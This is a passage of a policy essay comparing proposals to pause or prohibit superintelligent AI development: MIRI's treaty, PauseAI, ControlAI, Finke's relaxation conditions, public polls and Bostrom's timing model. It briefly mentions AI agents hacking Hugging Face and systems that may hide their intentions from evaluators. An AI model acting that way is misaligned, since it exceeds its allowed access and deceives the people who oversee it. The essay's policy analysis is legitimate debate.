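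Research is harder to check than data centres. Scher and colleagues hope to monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Carlsmith replies that being highly confident no secret project exists would require surveillance he finds "extremely scary". Monitoring skilled people also becomes less useful once AI systems can do the research. Scher and colleagues warned that their draft limits the training of models rather than their use, so governments should stop development before such systems exist. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models suggests that this is already a practical concern.

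They give two reasons for preparing a long halt. First, nobody knows how hard alignment is, and researchers will struggle to be confident in any solution. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Second, even if alignment proved easy, governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. World leaders could decide later that a shorter halt was enough.

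MIRI does not want a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- an alignment field with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

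They leave the details open, and leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), any fundamental change to the articles needs consensus on an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. The parties would review the agreement every three years, and any of them could leave with twelve months' notice. Over thirty years, there would be about ten reviews and seven or eight American presidential elections.

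None of the suggested conditions mentions enhanced people. This omission makes the treaty acceptable to more governments, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If present researchers cannot tell whether a solution works or is merely appealing, their consensus is poor evidence that it works. A record of solved problems would be better evidence, but it would still come from systems too weak to kill anyone.

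### What would the enhanced researchers do?

Carlsmith also worries about the motives of enhanced people. One standard argument for fearing AI is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, and he points out that this applies to humans too. People's values also differ, and small differences might matter a lot once someone has enormous power.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, while an AI may have drives that nobody understands. They admit that a power grab is a reasonable fear. To guard against one, they propose enhancing people slowly, starting with those who are visibly altruistic, and putting them to work in a well-designed institution.

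This is a good answer for adult volunteers. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will become altruistic, but an institution could still choose among the enhanced people once they grew up. Many would presumably not want the job, and raising children for a task they never agreed to is one of the ethical problems Carlsmith sets aside. The answer is weakest for emulations, because a person who can be copied a thousand times and run at a hundred times normal speed could gain power much as an AI could, even with an ordinary human character.

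Carlsmith's last objection is that the enhanced researchers may eventually have to work on aligning real AI systems. Someone would then have to permit the experiments, keep the results from leaking and decide when to go further, just as in a pause for alignment research. Emulated people could avoid this by carefully increasing their own intelligence and never returning to ordinary AI, but that would need its own safety tests.

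The best reply is that enhancement is meant to give the problem to people with a better chance of solving it, not to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these people to design superintelligence deliberately, instead of growing it through training as companies do now, which might require fewer dangerous experiments.

But governments would still have to decide whether to believe the enhanced researchers. The officials on the executive council would be ordinary people who, on this argument, cannot judge the solution themselves. They could ask the researchers to predict the results of many smaller experiments and check how often the predictions were right. That would be fairly good evidence of the researchers' judgement, though it would add more years to the halt.

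Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone who fears superintelligence to help shut down frontier AI development first, even if they don't support human enhancement. They want people to argue afterwards about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidise it.

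## What would governments do with the time, and would the restrictions ever end?

Human enhancement is probably the slowest proposed use of a pause, but building institutions is also slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect thirteen years after that. Several groups want governments to use a pause to build similar institutions for AI, but they disagree about what would have to happen before development could resume.

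### From a safety test to a permanent ban

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed one of the mildest versions in 2024. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty would stop nothing at first, but the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Their AI safety institutes would decide when that was. The treaty would work like a responsible scaling policy, except that governments would make the promise instead of companies. A lab could still develop a more general model if it convinced a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the Observatory gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

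Governments could therefore lift the restrictions one model at a time, without a new negotiation. The 0.002% limit would be hard to apply, though. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from decades of operation and from how often its pumps and valves fail, but nobody has failure rates for loss of control, and experts such as Paul Christiano and Andrew Ng disagree widely about the risk. A regulator who took the limit literally could hardly approve anything, so the treaty might become an unintended halt. It might also start too late. The Observatory wrote in 2024 that existing AI was far below the dangerous level, a claim that is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face.

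Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, doesn't want to wait for a threshold. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), he calls on governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, is more specific than most about what they would build. National regulators would license advanced AI and enforce a prohibition on superintelligence, with the aim of preventing anyone from building it for twenty years. Meanwhile, governments would set up three international bodies:

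- a safety commission to set limits on AI development and check that countries keep to them
- a joint research laboratory, where countries could develop AI together under strict controls
- a tribunal to settle disputes

Scientists would also learn to measure and predict what AI systems can do, so that engineers could eventually build powerful ones that stay under human control. Judging by the nuclear precedent, twenty years is not too long to allow for building the institutions. How long the science will take is much harder to predict, and letting the prohibition lapse before the science was ready would be dangerous.

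The protest movement PauseAI sets no end date for a pause. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty for all UN member states and an agency that would approve large training runs and new models. Developers could train general AI more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI accepts that nobody should ever train such systems. Solving alignment would not be enough, because PauseAI also wants strong democratic control over a technology it considers too powerful for any one company or country. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes nevertheless describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it emerged.

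PauseAI says much less about how anyone would reach the guarantee. Its agency would hold periodic meetings on safety research, but the proposal doesn't say who would do or fund the research. It also doesn't include a test for democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* adds that a pause could also come from persuading Nvidia, TSMC or ASML to stop supplying the industry, since nearly all AI chips depend on these companies. A pause that began this way would have no treaty, and so no agreed condition for ending.

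The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right. Under the statement, the prohibition would stay until most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. Both conditions are necessary, but the statement doesn't promise that meeting them would be enough to end the prohibition, so supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of a five-year halt can both sign it. It also leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained that the statement doesn't explain how a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander replied that a show of consensus can motivate people to develop the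 details.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. A later Congress could repeal a ban in an ordinary statute, so in that respect it would be easier to end than MIRI's draft treaty.

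StopAI, a protest group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent worldwide ban. Its members argue that no experiment could prove that an AI smarter than humans will stay safe forever. That is true, but no experiment could prove it of any other technology either, and someone who found the risk small enough could still go ahead. StopAI's other main reason, mass unemployment, is a better argument for a permanent ban, because even a perfectly aligned AI could take everyone's job.

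Supporters of a long pause don't have to decide at the start whether it would ever end. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the preferred plan is a global pause that hopefully lasts decades. People could spend that time on alignment or human enhancement, or "fortify" the pause so that it can last indefinitely.

### What has anyone asked the public?

If a prohibition can be lifted only with public support, opinion polls become part of the case for ending it. So far, pollsters have mostly asked whether people want a prohibition. In April 2023, YouGov told Americans about the Future of Life Institute's first letter and asked about a six-month pause. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that month but also told people that some experts disagreed. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute commissioned later polls about superhuman AI.

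| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% support |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
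| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% say not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

None of these polls asked people whether the purpose of a pause should be alignment research, new institutions, human enhancement or a ban. The 2025 American poll came closest, since it offered a condition for going ahead. But its headline figure combines people who would accept superintelligence if it were safe with people who would never accept it, and the two groups would disagree about when a pause should end.

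The gap between the two 2023 results suggests that support depends partly on how the question describes the experts. PauseAI cites 64% to 69% support for a pause among Americans. The higher figure matches YouGov's, but YouGov's respondents were considering a six-month pause, not a treaty that might never end.

### Writing an end into the treaty

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, studies relaxation conditions, which are tests written into a treaty to determine when its restrictions loosen or end. He imagines that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and that they raise the cap when they meet a condition.

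Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None sets a goal that would end the whole treaty once achieved. Their terms on ending are mainly withdrawal clauses, for countries that want to leave before the treaty has done its work. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which stood in the way of its missile defences. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though many countries don't recognise its departure.

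Most of these treaties had little need for a success clause. The countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, were not hoping that germ warfare would one day be safe enough to allow. A halt on AI would be unusual because many of its signatories would hope to have the banned technology eventually.

Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition:

- **Accuracy:** countries can meet it only if they have dealt with the risks, even when companies try to game it.
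- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether they have met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a country that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven options:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
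| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leaving the conditions to be written later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

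The "medium" accuracy rating in the incidents row looks generous. Finke himself calls an absence of incidents weak evidence, because the systems it comes from are less capable than those the treaty holds back. He adds that someone who wanted to prolong the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose.

Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high grade for accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other disruption. The signatories could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen far enough, but a country might weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being bound by its answer.

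Alternatively, they could give the council a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the limits once researchers had solved the problems. A computer can check a mathematical proof, which would settle most arguments about whether a problem was solved, but it can't check whether the proof's assumptions describe a real AI system.

Practical tests have a similar weakness. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people did so within five days. If governments had agreed to loosen restrictions once a safeguard passed the first test, they would have loosened them for one that wider testing soon defeated.

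Finke doesn't choose between these tests. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the deadline, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The period is four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

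This plan reflects how little anyone knows, but it makes ending the restrictions easier than keeping them. Extending the agreement requires consent, so a country that wanted to resume could refuse. Companies could also prepare for the deadline, which is one reason Finke gives fixed time limits a low grade for accuracy. MIRI's draft makes keeping the restrictions easier, because they continue until the United States and China agree to change them. No voting rule avoids both problems, so the drafters would have to decide whether it is worse to end a halt too early or too late.

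A fixed cap on computing power would also weaken as algorithms improved, even if nobody voted to relax it. At the rate of algorithmic progress Scher and colleagues estimate, a developer under the same cap could do after five years what would have taken about 240 times as much computation at the start. Finke acknowledges that his cap would not stop progress. To halt progress for the five years, the signatories would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research too.

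### Would governments ever restart?

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate week as Nora Belrose, feared that a pause would last too long. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Biologists soon lifted their moratorium on recombinant DNA, but moratoriums on human cloning and on nuclear tests above ground became lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension grew into a complete phase-out.

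Barnett thought an AI pause would go the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. If governments demanded proof, he doubted companies could supply it within decades. Computing power would also build up during the pause, so lifting it would look more dangerous every year, giving governments a reason to extend it again.

This is a serious objection to PauseAI's guarantee and, less directly, to the Observatory's 0.002%. David Manheim answered that governments need not lift all the restrictions at once and could allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe.

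Barnett's examples also differ from one another in important ways. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the treaty came in 1963. Germany could give up nuclear power on its own and buy energy elsewhere. An AI halt would last only as long as every country able to build advanced AI refrained from doing so, and Barnett thought that maintaining one for decades might require a world government with intrusive surveillance.

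In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates what people now alive would lose from a delay. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a friendly superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Compared with never building it, building it would increase their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

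Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. The best delay is then usually a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can study it directly. In his model, it is therefore often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, one of which is that it becomes a "de facto permaban".

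The timing model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the risk from AI is now 20%, then in the simplest version of the model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. At the real death rate, about 0.6 points would be enough, at least for the first few years.

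Bostrom's figures also give a rough limit on how likely a pause can be to become permanent and still be worthwhile. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Going ahead now gives people 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120, expected years of life. A pause that ends gives them 1,260, and one that never ends gives them 40. Ignoring deaths during the wait, the pause is better for them if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If it would cut the risk from 50% to 10%, the limit rises to about 46%. Someone who is very worried about AI could therefore support a pause even if there were a substantial chance that it would never end.

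All these calculations leave out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström considers that indefensible, and adds that most people would never accept such a gamble for a very long life. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that the analysis covers only part of the question. In an introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had shown in 2003 that, if future people count equally, a small reduction in extinction risk can justify even a very long delay.

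Katja Grace thinks the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause is misplaced. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares people with this fear to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people in the future will not forget about it and will be as able to make decisions as people are now. She admits she may be missing something, because the opposing view seems so strange to her.

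Her own 2022 essay describes a case she may be overlooking. Nobody forgot about strep A vaccines during the long US ban on testing them in humans, but that was not enough to end the ban. AI development is much more likely to restart, because AI has far richer backers than those vaccines had and several governments would fear falling behind, though a restart could still take decades.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) gives an economic version of the fear. AI is advancing quickly because investment keeps growing, and a pause would break that momentum. Investors might not come back, and progress would then depend on improvements in computer chips, which are slower.

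That is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but not to expect a permanent halt. The price of computation has halved every two to three years. If that continued for thirty years, the same training run would cost at most a thousandth of what it does now, and developers would need far less investment to begin again. Governments could prevent this by also restricting advances in chips and algorithms, which PauseAI suggests they consider. Such limits would make a long halt easier to enforce, but would also remove the main pressure to end it.
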